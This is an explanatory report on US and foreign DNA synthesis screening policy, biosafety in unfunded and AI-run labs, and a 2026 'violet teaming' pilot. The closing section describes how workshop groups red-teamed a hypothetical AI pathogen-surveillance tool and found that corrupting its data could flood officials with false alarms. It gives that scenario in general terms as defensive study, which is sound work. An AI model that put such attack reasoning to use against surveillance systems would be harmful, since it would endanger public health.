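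Customers also worry about secrecy, since an order can reveal an unpatented product. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a free system called SecureDNA that encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them. The encryption also stops people from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. Tests have found gaps in the checks on both orders and customers.

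### From company practice to federal policy

Companies started screening before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first, tried out screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006, after an embarrassing newspaper investigation, it formed a consortium with six other firms to agree on common practices.

The founders also wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. A 2004 law had made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but it defined smallpox so broadly that the law arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine. Suppliers feared they could commit a crime by filling an ordinary order. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five suppliers founded the IGSC in 2009.

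In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update than a law and needed no regulator. The health department published the guidance in 2010. A review began in 2018, lapsed, and restarted in 2020. It led to new guidance in October 2023 that also covered RNA and benchtop synthesis machines.

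That same month, President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), set out the terms and anticipated that other funders might adopt them. Suppliers would declare their own compliance. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the requirement was due to start on 26 April. On 5 May, he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

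They took 15 months longer than that. In the meantime, ASPR's official web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that a new version was coming. Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied. The 2023 guidance could be read as still in effect, but some researchers thought the 2024 framework had cancelled it.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

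- **Recipients of federal life-science money** must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- **Certified suppliers** must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with approved software, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Benchtop machines** must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
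- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both suppliers and their software.

The penalties apply to funding recipients. Those who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

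The biggest change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier will check whether its screening works. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls this real progress, according to 王, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money it needs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a later administration can rewrite it.

### The bills in Congress

A law would be harder to undo and could cover buyers who take no federal money. Senator Cotton's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which also proposes a governance sandbox, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years. Inspectors would test suppliers at random intervals. Suppliers that failed would get a grace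 period to fix the problem, after which the government could sue for damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company.

The bill went to the Senate commerce committee in January. A House bill on the same subject followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

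A narrower bill has got further, passing from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. The bill would support NIST's work on screening standards and authorise $5 million a year for this from 2027 to 2031 (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 3029*, 2026). That would partly answer Endy's worry, although Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

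Some states have pursued their own rules. A 2022 California law requires the state university system to write purchasing guidance, and a bill from February 2026 would regulate suppliers directly. In 2021, Maryland considered certifying suppliers, but the sponsors withdrew the bill after a local technology association objected to a patchwork of state rules. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece by a signatory of an open letter for mandatory screening, also criticises the patchwork, but as a reason for Congress to act.

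### One order from three buyers

Suppose three vaccine researchers order the same piece of a regulated virus from the same certified American supplier after October 2027. One works at a university with federal grants, one at a US company funded only by private investors, and one at a foreign institute that receives no American money.

| Buyer | Under the 2026 policy | Under the Senate bill, if it passed |
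|---|---|---|
| Federally funded university | Must use a certified supplier, which must screen the order and verify the buyer | The supplier must screen the order and verify the buyer |
| Privately funded US company | No screening duty on either side | The supplier must screen the order and verify the buyer |
| Institute abroad | No screening duty on either side | Probably the same, but the text does not mention orders from abroad |

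The supplier may well screen all three orders anyway, because running two systems is inconvenient. But the company, unlike the university, could order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

Other laws still restrict some orders, depending on what the sequence is and where it is going. Some viral genomes and toxin genes are themselves on the government's list of controlled agents, so anyone in the United States needs permission to have them. Export controls may require a licence before the supplier ships the DNA abroad. Neither set of laws requires a supplier to check every order. If the foreign institute buys from a local firm with no American customers, only its own country's screening rules apply.

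The policy applies only to the university because it relies on the White House's power to tell agencies how to spend research money. A university that accepts a grant accepts its conditions. The private company has made no such agreement, so officials need authority from Congress to bind it. For this reason, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the White House to seek clearer authority over suppliers and benchtop machines.

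Private research is a fairly large gap. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders without federal funding could be quite different, since drug companies are among the biggest buyers.

### What a supplier loses by screening alone

Suppliers pay for screening, but most of the benefit goes to the public. The price of synthetic DNA has also fallen sharply relative to the wages of the experts who review flagged orders, so screening makes up a growing share of a supplier's costs.

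Screening can reduce a supplier's profit if its competitor doesn't screen. In an invented example, two suppliers each sell 10,000 genes a year at $100, and each gene costs $92 to make, so both earn $80,000. One starts screening, which adds $3 to the cost of each gene. If it keeps its price, its profit falls to $50,000. If it charges $103 and a quarter of its customers switch to the other supplier, it earns $60,000 and its competitor earns $100,000. If both have to screen and both charge $103, each earns $80,000 again, provided customers don't buy less.

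In 2009, two of the largest DNA suppliers announced a fully automated screening check, which was faster and cheaper than human review but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms were already doing better, and its backers withdrew it within months. So reputation restrains suppliers to some extent, at least the large ones whose methods people are watching.

A funding condition encourages DNA suppliers to screen orders because those that don't lose their federally funded customers. It has much less effect on firms that sell only to private buyers.

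### Who wants a mandate

Companies do not usually ask to be regulated. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, use a theory from political science to explain the unusual agreement. In this theory, policy changes when people recognise a problem, have a workable solution and find the politics favourable at the same time. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to January 2026. The count reflects attention more than achievement, because it includes letters, reports and bills, and none of the 18 is a law that Congress passed.

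Security officials support a mandate partly because US intelligence agencies have warned every year since 2022 about biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Those threats are a slightly odd argument for screening, since a government with its own DNA makers does not need to deceive an American one. The better security argument concerns small groups and individuals. Christine Wormuth, a former US Army secretary who leads NTI, argues that a digital idea becomes physical when someone orders DNA, and that voluntary checks leave gaps that matter more as design tools improve.

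AI companies became involved more recently. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) presents this as a rare point of consensus that the heads of the major AI laboratories also support. Their companies have an obvious interest in screening, because it adds a barrier after the model, applies to competitors' models and open ones too, and others pay for it. That does not make them wrong, but a DNA mandate is easier for an AI company to support than a rule about its own products.

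A mandate would remove the disadvantage DNA suppliers face when they screen orders and their competitors don't. It could also protect them from liability, because a firm that followed an official standard could show that it took proper care. Suppliers also know that one attack with mail-order DNA could ruin the whole industry. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the Senate bill's supporters.

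Mehta and Hopkins are not neutral, since they work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which publicly welcomed the Senate bill. They write that suppliers' support depends on the details, but they base this on confidential conversations with industry leaders, so readers cannot tell which details the suppliers dislike.

### What delayed it

A screening mandate has been delayed despite wide support. Mehta and Hopkins blame the change of president, cuts to the health department's staff and budget, a Congress that passes very few laws, and disputes over which bodies have jurisdiction. The change of president seems the clearest cause of the most recent delay. Both administrations wanted screening, but the second cancelled the first one's order before its own version was ready.

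Some of the delay was technical. In his order, Biden asked NIST for screening standards and the Department of Homeland Security for a way to test suppliers, but neither agency had finished when Trump revoked the order. Experts also disagreed for years about which sequences suppliers should screen for, so a mandate would have required screening without a defined list.

In 2010 Gronvall welcomed the voluntary guidance and argued against anything stricter, but by 2021 she was testifying in favour of Maryland's bill.

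### The industry's influence on the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Mehta and Hopkins worry mainly that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs that small ones cannot. If a supplier must spend $200,000 a year on reviewers, for example, the cost per order is $2 for a firm with 100,000 annual orders and $40 for a firm with 5,000.

Their remedy is a competitive market in outside screening services, based on public NIST standards, so that small suppliers can buy the kind of screening that large ones build themselves. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) adds that free screening software has already cut costs a lot. This works reasonably well for checking orders but less well for the rest of the work, because someone still has to call customers and decide whether their explanations make sense.

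Mehta and Hopkins also propose tax incentives and export finance for screening firms. That would create another industry with a stake in the rules, but one that would benefit from stricter ones. Aclid, which sells screening services, already endorses the Senate bill.

Industry influence is hard to tell apart from good advice. The draft framework of April 2024 covered any sequence found only in a regulated germ or toxin. After comments from outside experts and others, the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This change had a respectable scientific case and meant fewer false alarms and less work for suppliers, but it also left out genes whose function nobody yet understands. The Senate bill would let the public propose additions to the list, so at least suppliers would not be the only ones making suggestions.

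### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

No other government had a finished mandate by mid-2026 either.

| Place | Measure | Who would have to comply | Enforcement and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Loss of funding; full effect in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | No penalty comparable to losing US funding |
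| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, and fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal is the strongest of these on paper. Its maximum fines also rise with a company's revenue, unlike the Senate bill's. A supplier with annual revenue of $15 million would face the same $750,000 maximum under both, but one with $400 million could owe $20 million under the EU proposal and only $750,000 under the Senate bill. The Senate bill's cap is therefore relatively harder on small suppliers, which is the opposite of what someone worried about capture would want.

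New Zealand's experience shows the risk of putting screening in a bill about a much more controversial subject. Few people there seem to object to screening itself.

### Whether American rules would spread

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States could do a lot to spread screening abroad without a treaty. American buyers account for about 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, so if US rules required screening, foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. They think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes further and says such rules would effectively set global standards, including for Chinese companies.

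There is some evidence for this. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the IGSC and declare that they screen, although China has no national guidance. Exporters have reason to look respectable to American customers. But BGI and Tsingke joined the IGSC voluntarily, before any American mandate existed, and their declarations don't show whether their screening works.

The evidence Mehta and Hopkins give for "half" is weak. Their source estimates how much American life-science research is federally funded, which doesn't show how foreign suppliers would treat their other customers. A supplier in Asia could screen its American orders and not the rest. The 2026 policy covers only some American buyers, so such a supplier has even less reason to change its practices.

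Many suppliers may have no American customers to lose. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, write that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without disclosing it. Often, though, they operate in countries, especially poorer ones, where national policy does not yet address screening. Free software and technical help would probably do more to increase screening there than the threat of losing American sales.

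The share of orders covered also overstates how much the policy reduces risk, because someone planning an attack has a reason to avoid suppliers that screen and an honest scientist doesn't. Covering half of all orders could therefore reduce the risk by much less than half.

Other governments did not wait for American market pressure either. The EU published its proposal in December 2025, when the United States had no federal screening requirement in force. Mehta and Hopkins themselves attribute New Zealand's interest to informal contacts between officials, and the British guidance closely resembles the American guidance of 2023. So governments seem to copy one another, but the market explanation is mostly a prediction. Researchers should be able to test it after October 2027 by counting the foreign suppliers that have sought American certification and checking whether they also screen orders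 from outside the United States.

### Cost, delay and small laboratories

Supporters answer the objection about cost with an analysis focused on Britain, cited by Franz and colleagues, which found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect something similar in the United States. Any such estimate is uncertain because it depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop it, and nobody knows either number well. If screening raised prices by 3%, a laboratory that spends $20,000 a year on synthetic DNA would pay $600 more.

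A flagged order can delay an experiment while the supplier asks questions, and researchers who study dangerous germs for good reasons will be flagged most often. The U.S. Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets four goals for 2030, including low cost and little friction for legitimate customers, and screening by more than 80% of suppliers.

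The faster review helps small companies and independent biologists less, because they would have trouble proving a track record, as they would when seeking vetted access to AI models. The 2010 guidance suggested that a supplier could ask such customers for references, which seems sensible and easy.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who supports the policy, expects it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers, 王 reports. A large university can hire another officer, but a small laboratory with federal money may not be able to. Buyers mainly have to choose a certified supplier, which is fairly simple, but the penalties may make institutions nervous. If one careless purchase can endanger everybody's grants, a university may require central approval for every order, and the delay would then come from the university rather than the supplier.

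Some scientists think screening is largely for show. As Epstein and colleagues describe this view, researchers already work under institutional oversight, so screening them adds little. This is a reasonable point about university virologists, but it is weaker for buyers with no institution, and the 2026 policy covers those buyers only if they take federal money. The objection therefore applies more to the policy's present scope than to screening in general.

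Honest buyers also need a way to appeal when a supplier refuses their order. In 2010 the health department rejected a proposal for appeals, arguing that companies already refuse orders for many reasons. That was reasonable when a refused customer could try another supplier. If every supplier has to apply the same list, a customer refused by mistake at one could be refused by the others too. The Senate bill offers suppliers help with ambiguous orders but gives customers no way to appeal.

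## Laboratories outside established safety oversight

A DNA supplier can check what a laboratory orders, but not how people handle the material once it arrives. Handling is a matter of biosafety, but most work on AI and biological risk has concentrated on deliberate attackers. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that accidents need more attention.

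Laboratories already have accidents, in secret weapons programmes as well as ordinary research. The concern is that AI lets more people attempt more advanced biology, and that some of these newcomers will handle dangerous materials at the edge of the usual rules or outside them. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors. Their aims are harmless or unclear, and they include under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and new entrants with no biosafety capacity.

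### What is known and what is predicted

The claim about accidents has the best support. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy brief for CSET, lists familiar causes such as spills, needle injuries, animal bites and equipment failures. *Unmet Expectations* cites surveys and interviews suggesting that many life scientists fail to report accidents, so official records probably miss many of them. The rate of accidents per experiment is therefore much less certain than the fact that they happen.

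The claim about AI rests partly on evidence and partly on forecast. AI has increased how much biology an established laboratory can do, as OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks showed. It is less clear whether AI is also bringing in beginners. Many novices in Active Site's trial grew cells without AI, so keen amateurs could already do some of this work.

At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. The AutoDNA study does not show that novices could use the laboratory for dangerous work. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and stepped in when equipment failed.

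GovAI says only that AI "may" raise the total risk of accidents and "may" increase the number of gray zone actors. Whether the total rises depends on the accident rate as well as the amount of work. In a hypothetical example, established laboratories run 100,000 experiments a year with one accident per 1,000, and marginal ones run 2,000 with five per 1,000, for a total of 110 accidents. If AI increases the established work by half and the marginal work fivefold, the total rises to 200. But if robots and better advice also halve both accident rates, the total falls to 100. Robots keep people from handling samples directly, though they can also repeat a bad instruction many times before anyone notices.

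### How weak safety can aid misuse

Suppose a small company keeps 300 tubes in an unlocked freezer, and nobody has updated the inventory for two years. If an employee takes a tube home, probably nobody will notice. If someone drops one, their doctor may not be able to find out what was in it. A lock and an accurate inventory would help with both problems.

GovAI argues that security and safety measures support each other. Security measures such as tracking materials and controlling access to them also prevent accidents, because only trained people handle the dangerous ones. Safety measures such as training, physical containment and reporting near misses (mistakes that could have hurt someone but did not) make it easier to spot work that breaks the rules.

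Batalis notes that researchers also commonly share materials informally, which can give unvetted people access to harmful ones. A supplier may have carefully vetted the laboratory it supplied but know nothing about another laboratory that later receives the material.

Poor biosafety helps a thief only if the laboratory has something worth stealing, so a hobbyist who stores harmless bacteria carelessly poses little security risk. Even at the major research university in *Unmet Expectations*, only 10 of 96 participants worked in laboratories with organisms from the second-highest of four risk groups, and none reported organisms from the highest.

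Safety and security can also conflict, most obviously over how much information to share. Emergency crews and neighbours are safer if they know what a laboratory holds, and other laboratories can learn from its mistakes, but the same information could help a thief. The US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research tries to address both concerns by encouraging institutions to put local residents on their review bodies and suggesting non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information.

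The other difficulty is that fear of blame discourages reporting. Batalis suggests no-fault reporting of accidents and near-accidents so that others can learn from them. But a missing tube might be a clerical error or a theft, so a security officer will want to question staff, and staff who expect an interrogation will report fewer missing tubes. A reasonable compromise is to protect anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, and to say clearly that the protection does not cover theft.

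### Who American oversight leaves out

A brief by Batalis found that US oversight of research works mainly through federal funding. Of the main federal mechanisms in the brief, only the Federal Select Agent Program applied regardless of who funded the research, and it covered only a limited list of agents. The standard American manual on laboratory biosafety is guidance and is not binding by itself.

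That was in December 2024. The July 2026 policy replaced one of the policies in the brief but still relies on funding. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not pay for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The policy also reaches some private work, but only at institutions that take federal life-science money:

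| Who does the research | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| University scientist with a federal grant | She must keep checking whether the project has become dangerous, and halt it if it has |
| Privately funded scientist at the same university | The university must assess the project and report any research of concern to its main federal funder each year |
| Start-up with only private investors | Nothing, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |
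| Hobbyist at home | Nothing, and the encouragement is probably not meant for her, since it addresses institutions |

A start-up that ignores the encouragement may find it harder to get federal money later, but that matters only if it wants a grant. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would take further legislation, and a working group will look at privately funded research. The November policy on DNA buyers has a similar gap.

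Batalis also describes laboratories that a funding rule would easily miss. People can rent space in a community laboratory or set one up at home with second-hand machines. They mostly do so for education or out of curiosity. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, had no biosecurity obligations in 2024, though many of the leading companies had adopted their own biosecurity practices.

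A laboratory without federal funding can still be safe. Some privately funded research on pathogens presumably takes place at large drug companies with better equipment and training than many universities have. Funding shows which laboratories the government does not oversee, but those may not be the laboratories where accidents happen.

Some institutions inside the system, such as a small college with one grant, may struggle to meet requirements that a large university can manage. Within 180 days of the policy's release, every institution with federal life-science funding must set up a review body of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and start annual training. Batalis notes that biosafety officers are often short of resources already, because institutions keep adding to their duties.

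### Visits instead of audits

Colorado State University's biosafety office oversees an unusually complicated set of laboratories, including more than 50,000 square feet of high-containment space. The research covers large animals, wildlife diseases and vaccine manufacturing. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Moritz, Blair and colleagues, 2023) describes how the office tries to make scientists want its help.

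Its staff say "lab outreach visit" instead of "lab audit" because scientists worry that somebody will shut down their research. All the staff have been life scientists. When they ask for a change that makes work harder, they explain why and invite the scientist to suggest another way of getting the same protection. They try to find every way to make the work possible before considering anything else. In return, experienced researchers come to them early for advice, and greenhouse managers and animal care staff tell them about other projects, some of which an inspector with a checklist would probably miss.

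The office takes a friendly approach but also has some authority. Scientists need approval from the office and the university's biosafety committee before they start, and in exceptional cases the office can bar someone from high-containment laboratories. According to Colorado State University's newer web page, *Biosafety Office*, the office's tasks include "laboratory audits", a term the staff had avoided, and the office reports noncompliance to regulators.

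The approach also takes a lot of time. Moritz and colleagues write that the staff cannot do a full formal risk assessment for every project, and that staff members differ in how much risk they tolerate. Because much depends on individual judgement, the approach would be hard to copy at a place with one inexperienced officer.

### Whether trust or penalties change behaviour

There is little direct evidence that the visits prevent accidents, because serious incidents are too rare to show whether the office's advice worked. A university that averages one serious infection every five years would have about a 40% chance of seeing no more than one in the next decade, even if the visits achieved nothing. The office therefore relies on indirect signs, such as whether scientists fill in forms correctly and whether relations with them improve. These are sensible things to watch, but a scientist can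 get on well with the staff and still be careless, and four of the six people who wrote the case study worked for the office.

*Unmet Expectations* reports an early 2022 survey of 127 life scientists at one American university about accidents, deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information. Most considered these risks less often than they thought a typical scientist in their field should. Among staff, students and postdoctoral researchers, 4 of 19 met their own standard for accidents and 1 of 24 met it for deliberate misuse. Most participants felt at least unofficially responsible for all three risks, but only seven thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider them.

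These numbers are small, self-reported and from one university, but they suggest that many scientists already accept the norm without acting on it. A lecture on why safety matters may therefore achieve less than making it normal to bring the subject up.

A randomised trial published in 2020 offers some support for this. Psychologists tested in 30 academic laboratories whether a structured meeting would encourage the use of a formal policy for deciding whose name goes first on a paper. Four months later, members reported more use of such policies. Authorship, like safety, is awkward to raise with a colleague. But the trial relied on self-reports, and nobody seems to have run a comparable one on biosafety.

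Penalties work on people who do not want to cooperate, and outside inspectors are less likely to overlook mistakes out of friendship. The July policy, like the DNA screening policy, can cut off an institution's federal life-science funding for up to five years. It also lets a review board audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. In the survey, about 70% of participants had received training on accidents, which is often mandatory, while 13% had received training on deliberate misuse. This indirectly suggests that requirements get people to attend training, but most participants still fell short of their own standard for thinking about accidents.

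Heavy penalties can also discourage people from looking for problems. Under the U.S. Government policy, a scientist who discovers that her project has become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. She can lose her funding if she fails to recognise and report the danger. This gives her good reason to report a clear case, but she may prefer not to ask about an ambiguous one. The American Society for Microbiology would prefer that the government fund safe facilities and training rather than prohibit research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

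Colorado State's combination seems better than either method alone, because scientists get help early and the biosafety office can still refuse approval. But hobbyists have no biosafety office to visit them and no grant that could be withdrawn.

### Reaching people with no grant and no safety office

GovAI recommends four measures that depend less on federal funding:

- AI companies would ask for proof of good biosafety before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological capabilities, and suppliers of other risky tools would do the same.
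- A central registry would collect accidents and near misses in work that involves AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors would consider biosafety standards when deciding whom to support.
- Self-driving laboratories would get containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

The first would give a start-up a practical reason to improve, but it would do little about people who use open models. It could also exclude careful people who have no institution to certify them, like the independent biologist who wants OpenAI's vetted access. A community laboratory might be able to certify its own members, since its managers see how they work.

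Investors can influence a company that has never applied for a federal grant. Insurers would struggle to price biosafety fairly without accident data, so the use of insurance depends partly on the registry. It is also at an early stage. In October 2026, NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* was still calling for insurers, lawyers and biosecurity specialists to work out together how to prevent harm and who should be responsible for it.

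The registry may be the most useful of the four, because it would provide data to test GovAI's forecast. It would need to record how much work laboratories do as well as how many accidents they have, since otherwise better reporting would make laboratories look less safe. Gray zone laboratories are the least likely to report, so the registry would probably need to accept anonymous reports.

A short checklist is a much cheaper measure. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office offers one free to scientists worldwide to help them decide quickly whether a project could be misused. It resembles the quick first question that Evans's reforms imply. Hobbyists could also use it, but they would not be required to.

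### Accidents and deliberate attacks

One objection is that a well-run campaign against laboratory spills could divert money and attention from preventing attacks, which are rarer but could kill far more people. GovAI accepts this comparison of the risks but replies that biosafety should be the foundation of a layered defence, not a substitute for measures against the worst attacks, and that safer laboratories also prevent some misuse.

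The case for biosafety programmes depends partly on how much misuse they prevent. For illustration, imagine that accidents kill 10 people a year and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million, which averages 100 deaths a year. Halving the accidents would save an average of 5 lives a year, and so would making the attack 5% less likely. A biosafety programme that did both would save twice as many lives as its effect on accidents alone. If it only reduced accidents, a security programme with a modest effect on attacks could easily be a better use of the money.

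Better biosafety would make theft harder for an insider and might expose a careless supplier of dangerous materials. It would do very little about a state programme or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which would not report its near misses to a registry. Hersman has complained that the field neglects states and organised groups, so she is unlikely to think biosafety is enough. The proposal also calls for separate work against weapons programmes.

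An accident with a virus that spreads easily could start a pandemic, just as an attack could. The objection also assumes that accidents are always the smaller danger, but GovAI says only that they "usually" have less severe consequences. There is a strong case for biosafety in the few laboratories that handle such viruses, whatever one thinks about attackers. The case for spending much on hobbyists who work with harmless bacteria is much weaker.

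Policy debates about AI have concentrated on attackers, as GovAI complains, but the survey suggests that laboratory training has dealt mainly with accidents. A biosafety officer who already visits laboratories could ask about misuse on the same visit with little extra work. The objection holds for her laboratory if she has to drop security checks to make time for the visits.

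## A workshop that followed one AI tool from design to use

Most tests of AI systems look at the tool alone, or at one stage of its use. In 2023 two American researchers proposed "violet teaming", an assessment that would also cover the people and institutions around the tool. In November 2026 a group in Washington reported on a pilot of violet teaming, which was the first as far as they knew.

### From red to violet

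Violet teaming takes its name from cybersecurity. A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses, and a blue team builds the defences. Purple teaming combines the two. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, Titus and Russell (2023) argue that all three consider only the technology. A violet team would also consider who benefits from a system, how people would use or misuse it, and what institutions would do with it. They credit the idea to Aviv Ovadya, who wrote about it in Wired that year.

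SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is close to red teaming, and it found a specific flaw for OpenAI to fix. But a team looking for flaws has little reason to ask whether a health agency could run the tool, or what the agency would lose without it.

The boundary is blurred because some people also want red teams to ask wider questions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, examines who gets to define bad model behaviour and whose interests the testing protects.

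Titus and Russell want to know how people act "with, through, and because of" AI, but are vague about how to find out. They list about a dozen fields that could help, including anthropology, criminology and the study of organisations. Yet their main biological example is a model that checks its own DNA and protein designs for hazards, which an ordinary blue team could have proposed. They also suggest that the US health department convene violet teams with expertise in AI and biotechnology, without mentioning social scientists. The omission is a little surprising because Cohen (2023), in *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute’s Artificial Intelligence Division*, describes Russell as a social anthropologist.

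### Advisers, adversaries and managers

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a kind of disease surveillance that monitors samples from people and the environment for any organism that might cause disease, instead of testing for a list of known ones. The AI tool was hypothetical, but participants had to keep it within current technical limits.

The participants worked in groups of four or five. The organisers tried to give each group a surveillance researcher, someone who builds biological or AI tools, someone who runs or advises government programmes, and a security specialist. The workshop had three sessions, each with about an hour of discussion and then a short debrief.

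In the first session, the groups advised the US Department of Defense on which AI capabilities would most help its surveillance programmes. They then played a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm with a biological agent, and decided whether the capability they had just proposed was worth acquiring. In the last session, they played government managers who had to put the capability into use and deal with the weaknesses they had found.

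The groups found that their surveillance capabilities were of little use for designing a more dangerous pathogen, which had been the main concern in public discussion of AI and biology. Building them into an attack made the plan less efficient and more complicated than the alternatives. The more relevant danger was to the surveillance system itself. Someone who corrupted its data or broke into it could cause false alarms, which might distract officials from a real attack or make them lose confidence in the system.

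An example with invented numbers shows how easily that could happen. Suppose a system analyses 100,000 samples a year. One contains a dangerous new pathogen, and the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Officials get about 11 alarms a year, one of them real. If an intruder adds 40 false ones, only 1 alarm in 51 is real, and officials who have already investigated 30 false alarms may not hurry to check the next.

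One group proposed that an official call the laboratory to check any high-consequence result before anyone acts on it. This works even if an intruder has got past the computer security, and 51 calls a year would take little work. It would help less if the laboratory itself believed the false result.

The experts on government also pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, so the group revised it. They raised other constraints too, including secrecy rules, unstable funding and limits on sharing data. A team of biologists and programmers alone could easily have recommended something that no agency was able to do.

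Batalis and colleagues think the order of the sessions mattered. The groups knew from the start that they would get a chance to fix the problems they found, which seemed to make them more candid about weaknesses. They had also begun with a tool they considered valuable, so they looked for ways to save it. This is plausible, but the order could also have the opposite effect. People who have just proposed a tool and know they will soon have to make it work have some reason to play down its weaknesses.

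### How much one pilot can show

The main finding is believable, partly because it isn't very surprising. A surveillance tool identifies organisms in samples, and there is no obvious reason it would be good at designing them. The result is therefore weak evidence about protein-design models or chatbots that give virology advice. It is more useful as a warning about standard questions, because an assessor who asked only whether this tool could help design a pathogen would have been reassured and missed the false alarms.

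It is much less clear that violet teaming deserves the credit. Batalis and colleagues had no comparison group, and an ordinary red team with a good cybersecurity specialist might quickly have thought of false alarms. They could not know that some of the insights were "novel" and "non-obvious", as they call them, without finding out what the same people would have said in a different kind of meeting. They also don't report how many people or groups took part, so a reader can't tell how widely the groups agreed.

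Nobody could check whether the groups' judgements were accurate, because the tool did not exist. The organisers wrote the scenarios, moderated the groups, took the notes and interpreted the results. Alexander Titus, who had co-written the original proposal, advised them on the design. None of this is improper for a pilot, and Batalis and colleagues say that they did not do a systematic evaluation and that the method needs more evidence.

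A better test would be fairly easy to run. The organisers could recruit 60 experts, put half through the three sessions, and have the other half spend the same three hours red teaming the same tool. Outsiders could then rate the risks and remedies on each list without knowing which groups had produced it. To test accuracy, the groups could list the problems they expected from a real system that a health agency was about to introduce, then check two years later which had occurred. Attacks would probably be too rare to check this way, but false alarms, legal obstacles and budget problems would be common enough.

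Such a test would need a tighter scenario than the pilot had. The organisers left some details of the adversary session open, and groups sometimes spent their time arguing about what to discuss. A fixed scenario would make the groups easier to compare. But the most valuable ideas came out of these loose discussions, so tightening the scenario might make the exercise less inventive.

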